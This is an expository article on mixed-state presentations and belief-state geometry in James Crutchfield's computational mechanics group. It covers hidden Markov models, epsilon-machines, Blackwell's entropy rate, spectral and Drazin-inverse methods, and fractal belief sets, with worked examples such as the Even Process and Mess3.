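# Mixed-state presentations and the geometry of belief states in James Crutchfield's group

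## Belief states and the entropy problem they came from, 1957 to the 2000s

A mixed-state presentation (MSP) is a mathematical model of what an observer knows while watching a random process. The process moves at random among hidden states and emits one visible symbol at each move. An observer who knows the rules of the process can use the symbols to calculate the probability of each hidden state, and can update these probabilities with each new symbol. Each such list of probabilities is called a mixed state, or belief state. The MSP consists of every belief state the observer can reach and the transitions that the symbols cause between them.

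James Crutchfield, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, has developed the theory of mixed-state presentations with his students and collaborators. Their field, computational mechanics, studies how much of its past a system stores, how that information is organized, and how it shapes what the system does next. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), Crutchfield traces the field to the 1970s and early 1980s, when physicists reconstructed chaotic attractors, the geometric forms behind certain kinds of irregular motion, from measurements of turbulent fluids. Related methods could also recover equations of motion, but only if the researcher first chose a suitable mathematical form. To avoid that choice, Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed in 1989 to define a system's states by what they predict. The statistician David Blackwell had already used belief states in 1957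 to work on a problem about entropy.

### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model has N states, a finite alphabet of symbols, and one N-by-N matrix T^(x) for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Adding these matrices over all symbols gives T, the matrix of state-to-state probabilities. The stationary distribution π, which satisfies π = πT, gives the long-run fraction of time the model spends in each state. Many different models can generate the same process, meaning the same symbol sequences with the same probabilities, and each is called a presentation of that process.

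*Equivalence of History and Generator ϵ-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) uses a two-state example called the Even Process. In state A, the model either emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to state B. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A, so the number of 1s between consecutive 0s is always even. If the two options in A each have probability 1/2, the model spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B.

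This model is unifilar, meaning that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. An observer who learns the state once can therefore track it from then on without error.

### Causal states, randomness and memory

Crutchfield and Young assigned two pasts to the same causal state if the pasts give the same probabilities for every possible future. For the Even Process, these probabilities depend only on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, so there are two causal states, which correspond to A and B.

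The causal states and the transitions between them make up the epsilon-machine. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that it is the smallest unifilar model consistent with accurate prediction. Travers and Crutchfield showed that finite epsilon-machines have an equivalent definition that is easier to check. Under this definition, an epsilon-machine is a unifilar hidden Markov model in which every state can reach every other and any two states give different probabilities to at least one string of symbols.

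Two numbers, the entropy rate and the statistical complexity, summarise a process. The entropy rate is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the next symbol once the whole past is known. Formally, it is the limit of H(ℓ)/ℓ as ℓ grows, where H(ℓ) = −Σ Pr(w) log₂ Pr(w) is the Shannon entropy of blocks w of ℓ symbols. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states. In *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), Crutchfield interprets it as the memory an agent needs for prediction. A fair coin has an entropy rate of 1 bit and a statistical complexity of zero, because past flips give no information about future ones.

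Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory (1948) already gave a direct formula for the entropy rate of a unifilar model. The rate is the average of the states' next-symbol entropies, weighted by the fraction of time spent in each state. The Even Process spends 2/3 of its time in state A, where the two symbols are equally likely, and 1/3 in state B, where the next symbol is certain, so its entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit per symbol. Its statistical complexity is the entropy of the state probabilities (2/3, 1/3), about 0.918 bits.

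### How a belief moves

Write the observer's belief as a row of numbers η, where η_i is the probability that the model is in state i. Geometrically, a belief is a point in a simplex: a line segment for two states, a triangle for three. The chance that the model now emits x and lands in state j is the sum over i of η_i T^(x)_ij, which is entry j of the row ηT^(x). Adding the entries gives the chance of seeing x at all,

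Pr(x | η) = ηT^(x)1,

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Once x has appeared, the observer discards every possibility in which it did not and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. The new belief is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1).

This is Bayes' rule in matrix form. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, build the MSP by applying it over and over:

1. Solve π = πT and take π as the first belief, since an observer with no data can do no better.
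2. For each belief on the list, compute the probability of every symbol.
3. For each symbol that can occur, compute the new belief, and record a transition that carries the symbol and its probability.
4. If the new belief is already on the list, merge the two. If not, add it.
5. Go on until no new beliefs turn up, which may never happen.

An observer of the Even Process quickly learns its state. The observer starts with the belief (2/3, 1/3). A 0 can only come from A and leads back to A, so it moves the belief to (1, 0). A 1 moves the starting belief to (1/2, 1/2), and a second 1 moves it back to (2/3, 1/3). The observer alternates between these two uncertain beliefs until the first 0 arrives. After that, the observer always knows the state, and each 1 switches the belief between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The MSP therefore has four states, two of them transient, and removing the transient states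 leaves the epsilon-machine. Jurgens and Crutchfield note that this removal always recovers the epsilon-machine when the starting model is itself an epsilon-machine.

The MSP is unifilar whatever the starting model, because the update formula gives exactly one new belief for each belief and symbol. If a symbol could have led to several hidden states, the new belief assigns probability to all of them. The MSP also generates the original process. When the symbol probabilities along a string w are multiplied, the denominators cancel, leaving πT^(w)1, where T^(w) is the product of the matrices for the symbols in w. This is the probability of w under the original model.

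The cost is in the number of states.

### Two hidden states, infinitely many beliefs

Jurgens and Crutchfield illustrate this with the Simple Nonunifilar Source, a model with two states and two symbols, a square and a triangle. From state 1 it always emits a triangle, then stays with probability 1 − p or moves to state 2 with probability p. From state 2 it emits a triangle and stays with probability 1 − q, or emits a square and returns to state 1 with probability q. Both transitions from state 1 emit a triangle, so the model is not unifilar.

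Set p = q = 1/2. The rows of the triangle matrix are then (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/2), and those of the square matrix are (0, 0) and (1/2, 0). A square can only end in state 1, so after a square the belief is (1, 0), complete certainty. Then a triangle must follow, and it destroys the certainty, because the model may or may not have moved: the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2). For the next triangle, multiplying (1/2, 1/2) by the triangle matrix gives (1/4, 1/2). These sum to 3/4, and rescaling gives (1/3, 2/3). One more triangle gives (1/4, 3/4). After n triangles the belief is

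(1/(n+1), n/(n+1)).

These are all different, so two hidden states yield infinitely many belief states. The starting distribution π is (1/2, 1/2), which is the belief for n = 1, so this example has no transient beliefs to trim.

The observer also cannot merge any of these beliefs, because each gives a different chance that the next symbol is a square. That chance is half the weight on state 2, or n/(2(n+1)). Each belief is therefore a separate causal state, and the epsilon-machine has infinitely many states, one for each possible number of triangles since the last square. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, put the statistical complexity at about 2.71 bits, which is finite because long runs of triangles are rare. Predicting this process takes more memory than the 1 bit suggested by the two-state model that generates it.

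*Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) derives the beliefs for all p and q. It shows that their distance from their limit shrinks exponentially when p and q differ, but only as 1/n when they are equal. If p is smaller than q, the weight on state 1 settles at 1 − p/q, so the observer never becomes sure of state 2, however many triangles it sees.

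### Blackwell's entropy problem

Shannon's entropy formula requires a unifilar model. Blackwell asked what replaces it when an observer sees only labels for the states of a Markov chain, and several states may share a label. This setting is equivalent to the general hidden Markov model. He presented his paper, "The entropy of functions of finite-state Markov chains", at a conference in Liblice, Czechoslovakia, in November 1956, and it appeared in Prague in 1957, according to the bibliography in Celebratio Mathematica's *Information theory*.

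His answer keeps the form of Shannon's average but takes it over beliefs instead of hidden states. In the notation of Jurgens and Crutchfield,

h = −∫ dμ(η) Σ_x Pr(x | η) log₂ Pr(x | η).

The inner sum is the next-symbol entropy for an observer with belief η. The measure μ, now called the Blackwell measure, is the long-run distribution of the observer's belief over the simplex. The formula works because the belief contains all the past information relevant to the future, so the next symbol is as uncertain given the current belief as it is given the whole past.

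Blackwell did not give a general way to evaluate the integral, and Jurgens and Crutchfield credit him with showing that the entropy rate has no closed form. The difficulty is that μ is defined only implicitly. If beliefs are drawn from μ and each is updated with a random next symbol, the updated beliefs must also be distributed according to μ. Usually the set of beliefs is uncountable, often a fractal, and nobody can write μ down.

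For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, the long-run weight of each belief can be calculated exactly. Belief n+1 can be reached only from belief n, when the source emits a triangle, which happens with probability (n+2)/(2(n+1)). The weight of belief n+1 is therefore the weight of belief n times that probability. Since the weights must sum to one, belief n has weight (n+1)/2^(n+2), and the integral becomes a sum.

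| Triangles since last square | Belief | Chance of a square next | Long-run weight | Next-symbol entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.811 |
| 2 | (1/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | 3/16 | 0.918 |
| 3 | (1/4, 3/4) | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.954 |
| 4 | (1/5, 4/5) | 2/5 | 5/64 | 0.971 |

Multiplying the last two columns and continuing down the infinite table gives an entropy rate of about 0.678 bits per symbol.

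Shannon's formula, applied directly to the two hidden states, overestimates or underestimates the entropy rate depending on what one counts. Each state has two outgoing transitions of probability 1/2, so counting transitions gives 1 bit. This is too high because it treats staying in state 1 and leaving it as different outcomes, though both emit a triangle. Counting symbols gives 0 bits for state 1, which can only emit a triangle, and 1 bit for state 2, for an average of 0.5 bits. This is too low because it assumes the observer can see the hidden state. Travers and Crutchfield use the symbol count as a general lower bound on the entropy rate in *Infinite Excess Entropy Processes with Countable-State Generators* (2011). For a unifilar model, both counts give the correct entropy rate.

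Birch (1962), in *Approximations for the Entropy for Functions of Markov Chains*, gave upper and lower bounds that approximate the entropy rate without a closed form. The upper bound is the uncertainty about the next symbol given the last few symbols. The lower bound is the uncertainty that remains if the observer also knows the hidden state just before those symbols. The two converge as the number of symbols grows. For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, conditioning on one preceding symbol puts the entropy rate between 0.656 and 0.689 bits, and conditioning on two puts it between 0.672 and 0.680. But these bounds reveal little about how the observer's beliefs are organised, which is what later interested Crutchfield's group.

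### From causal states to mixed states

Others had grouped pasts by the futures they predict before Crutchfield and Young did. Cosma Shalizi (2016), in *Prediction Processes*, counts at least six independent inventions of the idea. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had a version without dynamics around 1970, as part of a theory of explanation. In 1975, the probabilist Frank Knight published what Shalizi considers the most mathematically complete treatment, covering continuous time and processes whose statistics change over time. Machine-learning researchers developed equivalent constructions around 2000, including Herbert Jaeger's observable operator models and the predictive state representations of Littman, Sutton and Singh. Travers and Crutchfield also note a related construction in symbolic dynamics, the Krieger cover, which groups pasts by which futures are possible, regardless of their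 probabilities.

Grassberger and Crutchfield have quarrelled openly over priority. In *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that*, Grassberger (2017) says that his 1986 paper already contained the minimal unifilar model and its entropy, which he later named forecasting complexity, and that he explained them to Crutchfield at a workshop in 1987. Crutchfield, in a history published the same year, rejects the claim as based on false memories. Outsiders cannot settle what the two men said at the workshop, but Grassberger has a strong case on the definitions, because the entropy of the states of the minimal unifilar model is what Crutchfield and Young called statistical complexity. Crutchfield and Young went further by trying to infer such models from data. Grassberger says he deliberately avoided doing so at the time and now considers that a mistake. Shalizi,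 who was Crutchfield's student but joined the group only in 1998, credits the complexity measure to a "hint" in Grassberger and an "explicit program" in Crutchfield and Young.

Grassberger also objected that if a model includes transient states, its states no longer divide up the possible pasts, because the start state stands for all of them at once. Crutchfield answers that different questions call for different kinds of state. The 1989 paper used infinitely long pasts, which lead only to recurrent causal states, the ones a process keeps coming back to. Later work allowed finite pasts, including the empty one, which added transient causal states. According to Crutchfield, these suggested the more general notion of mixed states, which describe what an observer knows while still finding out what state the process is in. On that reading, the objection is much weaker, because a belief state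 depends on a finite string of observations and need not correspond to any class of infinite pasts.

Infinite sets of states entered the group's work differently, through *The Calculi of Emergence*, in which Crutchfield considered an agent whose model keeps gaining states as its accuracy improves. He proposed moving to a more powerful class of machine in which the description is finite again. For one hidden Markov example, this meant adding a resettable counter. Such a counter is also enough for an observer of the Simple Nonunifilar Source. Most models can't be simplified this way, though, and the MSP approach studies the infinite set directly.

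By the end of the 2000s the group was studying in its own right how an observer comes to know a process's state. In *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010) asked how much information an observer must extract from the symbols to know exactly which state a process is in, and so be synchronized to it. The answer depends on the model as well as on the process. Someone watching the Simple Nonunifilar Source learns the hidden state at every square and loses it at the next triangle. If the same observer uses the infinite epsilon-machine, they synchronize at the first square and stay synchronized forever.

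Riechers and Crutchfield (2018), in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I*, define the synchronization information as the sum of the observer's average uncertainty about the causal state before any symbol, after one symbol, after two, and so on without end. In the Even Process, the observer stays uncertain only while every symbol seen so far is a 1. The average uncertainty starts at 0.918 bits, then falls to 0.667, 0.459 and 0.333, halving every two symbols, and the series sums to about 3.17 bits. One can compute this sum by hand because there are only two transient beliefs, but for larger models it requires the eigenvalues of the matrix that governs transitions among beliefs.

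## Spectral methods for the dynamics of belief, 2013 to 2018

An observer who has seen only a few symbols of a process predicts it less well than one who has seen many. The average uncertainty about the next symbol given the L − 1 symbols before it, written h(L), is Birch's upper bound on the entropy rate h, and it falls towards h as L grows. It is also the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor, such as a neural network, can reach with L − 1 symbols of context. A modeller who keeps only those symbols mistakes h(L) − h bits of predictable structure per symbol for noise.

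Computing h(L) directly requires the probability of every word of length L and of length L − 1, because h(L) is the difference between the block entropies at those two lengths. A process with two symbols can have more than a billion words of length 30, and making the words one symbol longer can double that number. Between 2013 and 2018, Crutchfield's group replaced the list of words with powers of a single matrix, then used the eigenvalues of that matrix to sum infinite series exactly.

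### From words to powers of a matrix

Let W be the matrix of transition probabilities between the belief states of the MSP. The group writes a row of numbers as ⟨a| and a column as |b⟩, so that ⟨a|M|b⟩ is a single number. The row ⟨δ_π| puts all the probability on the observer's first belief, π, and the column |H⟩ lists the next-symbol entropy at each belief. Crutchfield, Ellison and Riechers (2013), in *Exact Complexity*, showed that

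h(L) = ⟨δ_π|W^(L−1)|H⟩.

The observer starts at π. Multiplying by W once for each symbol gives the probability of each belief after L − 1 symbols, and multiplying the result by |H⟩ gives the average uncertainty. As in Blackwell's formula, the belief replaces the whole past. Because the MSP is unifilar, the probability of each labelled transition is also the probability of its symbol.

Using the matrix reduces the computation because words that lead to the same belief no longer have to be treated separately. Riechers and Crutchfield estimate that the direct method takes on the order of N³L|A|^L operations for N hidden states, |A| symbols and histories of length L. With the matrix, the number is on the order of LR³, where R is the number of beliefs, so for a fixed, finite R it grows in proportion to the length of the history.

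### The Even Process worked through

For the Even Process, W is a four-by-four matrix with one row for each belief. The table lists its nonzero entries and the entries of |H⟩.

| Current belief | Next belief and its probability | Next-symbol entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) with probability 2/3; (1, 0) with probability 1/3 | 0.918 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) with probability 3/4; (1, 0) with probability 1/4 | 0.811 |
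| (1, 0) | (1, 0) again with probability 1/2; (0, 1) with probability 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) with certainty | 0 |

Repeated multiplication by W gives the following values, with the beliefs in the same order.

| L | Probability of each belief before symbol L | h(L) in bits | Excess over 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| 2 | (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.874 | 0.208 |
| 3 | (1/2, 0, 1/3, 1/6) | 0.792 | 0.126 |
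| 4 | (0, 1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | 0.770 | 0.104 |
| 5 | (1/4, 0, 1/2, 1/4) | 0.730 | 0.063 |

The excess halves every two symbols, and the eigenvalues of W explain why. An eigenvalue λ belongs to a pattern of probability across the beliefs that each step multiplies by λ. If W has enough such patterns to build any starting distribution, it is diagonalizable, and its powers are

W^L = Σ λ^L W_λ,

where the projection matrix W_λ picks out the part of a distribution that belongs to λ. Only the numbers λ^L change with L.

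Here the eigenvalues are 1, −1/2, 1/√2 and −1/√2. The last two come from the loop between the two uncertain beliefs. Riechers and Crutchfield give a rule for such loops: the eigenvalues of a simple cycle of n beliefs are the nth roots of the product of its transition probabilities. The loop has probabilities 2/3 and 3/4, whose product is 1/2, so the eigenvalues are the two square roots of 1/2. Projecting ⟨δ_π| onto each pattern gives

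h(L) = 0.6667 + 0.2726 (1/√2)^(L−1) − 0.0209 (−1/√2)^(L−1).

The eigenvalue 1 gives the entropy rate. The eigenvalue −1/2 is missing because its weight is exactly zero. It describes how the probabilities of the hidden states approach their stationary values, and a model that starts in its stationary distribution already has those values.

### Which matrix to use for which question

The missing eigenvalue, −1/2, does appear in the correlations between symbols. To find how often a 1 follows another 1 after L steps, one sums over all the symbols in between. This sum combines the labelled matrices T^(x) into the model's own matrix T, whose eigenvalues for the Even Process are 1 and −1/2. The average product of two symbols L steps apart is 4/9 + (1/18)(−1/2)^(L−1), where 4/9 is the value for independent symbols. The correlation therefore alternates in sign and halves in size with every symbol,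 while the excess uncertainty takes two symbols to halve, so judging the process's memory from its correlations would underestimate its length.

Entropy calculations can't sum over the intermediate symbols in this way, because the observer uses them to update the belief. Riechers and Crutchfield sort the common questions by the matrix they need:

| Question | Quantities | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| How do pairs of symbols correlate? | Autocorrelation, power spectrum | T of any model |
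| How predictable is the next symbol? | h(L), excess entropy, transient information | W from the MSP of any model |
| What does an observer need to learn to find the causal state? | Average uncertainty about the causal state, synchronization information | W from the MSP of the epsilon-machine |
| How well can an observer know the hidden state of a given model? | Average uncertainty about that state | W from the MSP of that model |

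For the last two questions, a column with the entropy of each belief itself replaces the column |H⟩. The result then depends heavily on the choice of model. For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, the average uncertainty falls to zero with the infinite epsilon-machine but settles at about 0.64 bits with the two-state model, so the sum over all L for the two-state model is infinite. Riechers and Crutchfield conjecture that no model of a process has a smaller sum than its epsilon-machine.

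### Adding up the excess

The excess entropy E is the sum of h(L) − h over all L. It equals the mutual information between the past and the future, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future. When W is diagonalizable, each eigenvalue contributes a geometric series, and Crutchfield and colleagues obtained

E = Σ_{|λ|<1} ⟨δ_π|W_λ|H⟩ / (1 − λ).

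The only earlier general closed form required two epsilon-machines, one for the process and one for the same process run backwards in time.

In the Even Process, the eigenvalue 1/√2 contributes 0.931 bits and −1/√2 subtracts 0.012, for a total of 0.918 bits. This equals the statistical complexity, so all the information an optimal predictor stores is shared with the future.

The factor 1/(1 − λ) makes slowly decaying patterns contribute more. An eigenvalue of 0.99 multiplies its weight by 100, while one of 0.5 multiplies it by 2. But Riechers and Crutchfield (2018) warn in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* against judging complexity by the largest eigenvalue alone, because the weights matter too.

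Two related sums, the transient information and the synchronization information, have nearly the same form. The transient information multiplies each excess h(L) − h by L before adding, so it is larger when structure takes longer to appear. Its formula has (1 − λ)² in place of 1 − λ. The synchronization information keeps 1 − λ but uses the entropies of the beliefs. For the Even Process, the transient information is also 2 log₂ 3, or about 3.17 bits. In general, the transient information never exceeds the synchronization information.

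### Beliefs that an observer holds only once

The Even Process is unusual because its W is diagonalizable. Someone observing it can return to their starting belief, whereas observers of most processes pass through a few early beliefs and never return to them.

Part II gives an example of this. The process strings together the blocks 0, 11 and 220, chosen independently with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 (one of the parameter settings in the paper). The model has four hidden states, and its own matrix T is diagonalizable. Suppose the first symbol an observer sees is a 2. It is equally likely to be the first or second 2 of a block. If the next symbol is another 2, it was the first, and if the next symbol is 0, it was the second. Either way, the observer now knows the hidden state and will never return to that evenly split belief.

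The starting belief and this one form a chain that the observer can pass through only once. The part of W that describes moves within the chain has the form

(0, a)
(0, 0)

with a greater than zero. Both its eigenvalues are zero. If it were diagonalizable it would have to be the zero matrix, which it isn't, although its square is. Algebraists call such a piece a Jordan block. Its effect does not fade gradually like that of other eigenvalues. It stops after a fixed number of symbols, here two.

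Those two symbols matter because the zero eigenvalue accounts for 0.99 of the blocks process's roughly 1.62 bits of excess entropy. The rest arises because an observer who has seen only 1s cannot tell which 1 of a pair comes next. The Even Process presents the same difficulty, with the same eigenvalues ±1/√2. The statistical complexity of the blocks process is 1.83 bits, so optimal prediction requires 0.21 bits more memory than the information shared by the past and future. The group calls this difference crypticity.

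Chains of this kind, which branch like a tree from the starting belief, are common. *Exact Complexity* contains one in its analysis of the tent map, a simple chaotic rule that folds the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. The observer records only which half of the interval the point is in. At the parameter value the paper uses, the epsilon-machine has four states and the observer passes through six transient beliefs, with a Jordan block of size two at eigenvalue zero.

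If the transient beliefs contain no loops, every eigenvalue they add is zero. The process then has finite Markov order, meaning that an observer can predict the future as well from a fixed number of recent symbols as from the whole past, and h(L) reaches the entropy rate exactly. For the MSP of the epsilon-machine, the size of the largest Jordan block for eigenvalue zero equals the Markov order. Riechers and Crutchfield describe belief dynamics as "generically nondiagonalizable". They support this with the usual shape of the transition graphs and with worked examples but do not prove it, and the Even Process is an exception.

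### The Drazin inverse

Jordan blocks complicate the formula for W^L, and infinite sums raise a second difficulty. If the eigenvalues of a matrix M all have magnitude less than 1, then I + M + M² + … is the inverse of I − M. But W always has the eigenvalue 1, so I − W has no inverse and the corresponding sum diverges. The sum of h(L) over all L also diverges when h is positive, because every term is at least h.

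In *Beyond the Spectral Theorem* (2016), Riechers and Crutchfield addressed both difficulties with a method they call the meromorphic functional calculus. It defines a function f of a matrix A through integrals of f(z)(zI − A)⁻¹ around small circles in the complex plane, one for each eigenvalue. Older definitions break down when f becomes infinite at an eigenvalue, as 1/z does at zero, but the new method still evaluates the integral there. For 1/z, the zero eigenvalue then contributes nothing, and the result is a matrix that inverts the part of A that has an inverse. Mathematicians already knew this matrix as the Drazin inverse, but had defined it by a list of axioms.

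With the Drazin inverse, written (I − W)^D, the excess entropy of any finite MSP is

E = ⟨δ_π|(I − W)^D|H⟩.

Written out by eigenvalue, this is

E = Σ_{λ≠1} Σ_m ⟨δ_π|W_λ(W − λI)^m|H⟩ / (1 − λ)^(m+1),

where m runs from 0 to one less than the size of the largest Jordan block for λ. If all the blocks have size one, only m = 0 remains and the earlier formula returns.

E can be computed without the integrals. Part I gives the identity (I − W)^D = (I − W + W₁)⁻¹ − W₁, where W₁ is the projection for eigenvalue 1, so one ordinary matrix inversion is enough. Riechers and Crutchfield point out that the inverted matrix is related to one that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell used in their 1960 textbook on Markov chains. Anyone who had W and wanted only E could therefore have found it with older tools. The functional calculus adds the breakdown by eigenvalue, which separates what the observer learns within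 a fixed number of symbols from what takes indefinitely long to learn.

### Structure that a power spectrum misses

The power spectrum shows how strongly a signal varies at each frequency. Engineers and physicists routinely use it to look for structure, but it depends only on correlations between pairs of symbols. Part II tests it on a process that outputs two random bits, then their exclusive-or (1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match), and repeats. Any two symbols are independent, even when one of them is the exclusive-or, so their mutual information is zero and the power spectrum is flat, like that of white noise.

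Yet a third of the symbols are determined by the two before them, so the entropy rate is 2/3 of a bit per symbol instead of 1. An observer who does not know where the groups of three begin can first predict better than chance at the third symbol, which equals the exclusive-or of the first two with probability 2/3. So h(1) and h(2) are both 1 bit, and h(3) is 0.918 bits.

The epsilon-machine has five states, but its MSP has 36, of which 31 are transient states that an observer can pass through while finding the rhythm. The transient states include two kinds of cycle, whose effects are multiplied by about 0.63 and 0.79 with each symbol. The kind that decays more slowly eventually dominates, but by then the observer has already removed much of the uncertainty.

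To display such structure, Riechers and Crutchfield define an excess-entropy spectrum,

E(ω) = Re⟨δ_π|(e^(iω)I − W)⁻¹|H⟩ + h/2,

which approaches the excess entropy as the frequency ω approaches zero. For the exclusive-or process it has visible features where the power spectrum has none. They acknowledge that other definitions have the same limit at zero frequency, and choose this one because it comes from the Fourier transform of h(L).

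The example shows that pairwise statistics can miss all the structure in a process. The power spectrum is still more practical in one respect, because an engineer can estimate it directly from a modest amount of data, whereas the new spectrum needs either a correct hidden Markov model or reliable entropies for long words.

### Where the method stops

The calculus assumes that the matrix or operator has at most countably many eigenvalues, and the worked examples in these papers have finitely many beliefs. The Simple Nonunifilar Source has infinitely many, but an observer who starts from π and sees L − 1 symbols can only hold one of the first L + 1 beliefs, so a matrix of that size still gives h(L) exactly.

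For most hidden Markov models, however, the long-run beliefs form an uncountable set. Different words then usually lead to different beliefs, so the list of beliefs grows about as fast as the list of words, and the matrix saves little or no work. Riechers and Crutchfield leave infinite-state processes for future work. They hope at least to get exact answers for a series of finite epsilon-machines that approximate such a process increasingly closely.

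## Entropy rate and fractal dimension of infinite belief sets, 2017 to 2021

An observer with finite memory has to round its beliefs when they form an uncountable set. In *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, Sarah Marzen and Crutchfield calculated how much memory this takes. They divided the simplex into cubes of side ε and supposed that the observer remembers only which cube contains its current belief. The observer then loses some information about the future, but this loss shrinks at least in proportion to ε because nearby beliefs give similar predictions.

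The memory needed depends on two fractal dimensions. The number of cubes that contain beliefs grows as (1/ε)^D₀, where D₀ is the box-counting dimension. But the observer's belief falls in some cubes far more often than others, so the memory in bits is the entropy of the cube probabilities. This entropy grows as D₁ log₂(1/ε), where D₁ is the information dimension, so halving the loss takes at most about D₁ more bits. Both dimensions are 1 for an evenly filled line segment and 2 for an evenly filled triangle, and for a fractal they usually fall between whole numbers.

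The usual alternative to rounding the belief is to remember the last few symbols. If a process generates 1 bit per symbol and each extra symbol remembered reduces the loss by 1%, halving the loss takes about 69 more symbols, or 69 bits. With a three-state model, rounding the belief takes about 2 more bits to halve the loss, however slowly the loss falls with each symbol remembered. Both figures are upper bounds for small losses. Marzen and Crutchfield expect that remembering recent symbols sometimes works better, but leave finding a rigorous example as an open problem.

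They also estimated how many states a modeller can justify from data. With T observations, the error in the measured loss is about 1/√T, so the number of justified states grows no faster than T^(D₀/2). For the Simple Nonunifilar Source, whose beliefs are only countably infinite, they predicted growth in proportion to log T, and simulations matched this prediction.

### Each symbol as a map

Alexandra Jurgens and Crutchfield found a way to study infinite belief sets without dividing up the simplex. In their paper on the Shannon entropy rate, they treat the update for each symbol x as a map from the simplex to itself. The process applies this map to a belief η with probability Pr(x | η). The MSP is then an iterated function system, a set of maps applied one after another at random.

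One of their examples has two hidden states and two symbols. With a suitable choice of parameters, the rows of the square matrix are (1/6, 1/3) and (0, 1/2), and those of the triangle matrix are (1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/6). Let u be the probability of state 1. A square changes u to u/3, and a triangle changes it to (u + 2)/3. After one symbol, u must lie in the bottom or top third of the interval from 0 to 1, and after two, in the bottom or top third of one of those thirds. In the long run, only the Cantor set remains, which is the fractal formed by repeatedly removing the middle third of every remaining interval.

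Belief sets are often fractal because every long-run belief comes from updating an earlier one on a symbol. The whole set therefore consists of smaller copies of itself, one for each symbol. The copies are usually distorted because the update divides by a probability that varies from belief to belief.

### The Mess3 family

Jurgens and Crutchfield return in several papers to a family of models with three states and three symbols. They give it no name, but later work on transformers calls it Mess3. It has two parameters, α between 0 and 1 and x between 0 and 1/2. With β = (1 − α)/2 and y = 1 − 2x, the matrices are:

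| Symbol | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (αy, βx, βx) | (αx, βy, βx) | (αx, βx, βy) |
| Triangle | (βy, αx, βx) | (βx, αy, βx) | (βx, αx, βy) |
| Circle | (βy, βx, αx) | (βx, βy, αx) | (βx, βx, αy) |

The model stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two states with probability x. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability α and each of the other two symbols with probability β.

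The observer updates its belief in two matching steps. First, it accounts for the possible move by changing each entry η_i to x + (1 − 3x)η_i, which makes it less certain and pulls the belief towards the centre of the triangle. Then it multiplies one entry, determined by the symbol, by α and the other two by β, and rescales the result. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.1, an observer at the centre who sees a square moves to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A second square leads to about (0.76, 0.12, 0.12), while a triangle leads to about (0.35, 0.49, 0.16).

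### Why one long run is enough

To use a single run of the process as a sample of the Blackwell measure, one needs to know that the starting belief eventually stops mattering. Jurgens and Crutchfield rely on a theorem that Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1957. It measures the distance between two beliefs by comparing the odds they give to each pair of states:

d(η, ζ) = max over r, s of |log[(η_r/η_s)(ζ_s/ζ_r)]|.

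Rescaling a belief does not change its odds, so only the multiplication by T^(x) matters. If every entry of that matrix is positive, the multiplication shrinks all distances by at least a factor of

(1 − √φ)/(1 + √φ),

where φ is the smallest value of t_rj t_sk/(t_sj t_rk) over all choices of two rows and two columns. For Mess3 with α = 0.6 and x = 0.1, φ is 1/64 and the factor is 7/9. If two observers start with different beliefs and see the same 20 symbols, the distance between them falls to less than 1% of its original value.

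The theorem does not directly apply to the many models whose matrices contain zeros. Jurgens and Crutchfield argue that almost every long word still contracts the simplex or sends all of it to one point, as a square does in the Simple Nonunifilar Source. They require only that the state-to-state matrix T be irreducible, meaning every state can reach every other, and aperiodic. That condition is too weak. One counterexample is a model with two hidden states that outputs fair coin flips, swapping states on heads and staying put on tails. Every entry of T is 1/2, so the condition holds, but an observer who starts at (0.9, 0.1) moves between that belief and (0.1, 0.9) forever. Mess3 avoids the problem whenever α and x lie strictly inside their ranges, because all its matrix entries are then positive.

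If the maps do contract, a theorem that John Elton proved in 1987 says that averages along one long run equal averages over the Blackwell measure. Blackwell's integral then becomes

h = −lim (1/ℓ) Σ_t Σ_x Pr(x | η_t) log₂ Pr(x | η_t),

where t runs over the first ℓ steps. In practice, one starts from any belief, calculates the next-symbol entropy, draws a symbol, updates the belief and repeats. After discarding an initial stretch, one averages the entropies.

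Successive beliefs resemble each other, so N samples carry less information than N independent ones. The error is about √(τ/N), where τ is the autocorrelation time, roughly the number of steps between effectively independent samples. An accuracy of 1% therefore requires about 10,000τ samples. Computation grows in proportion to the number of samples, whereas the number of words needed for Birch's bounds grows exponentially with word length.

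Much of this was already known. In 2000, Słomczyński, Kwapień and Życzkowski connected hidden Markov models to iterated function systems while computing entropy by integrating over fractal measures. Rezaeian's *Hidden Markov Process* (2006) used the same connection to derive integrals for the entropy rate and for what Rezaeian called the estimation entropy, the observer's long-run uncertainty about the hidden state. It also listed random simulation among the existing ways to calculate entropy rates. Jurgens and Crutchfield's main additions were to link the maps to causal states and to make large surveys of models practical.

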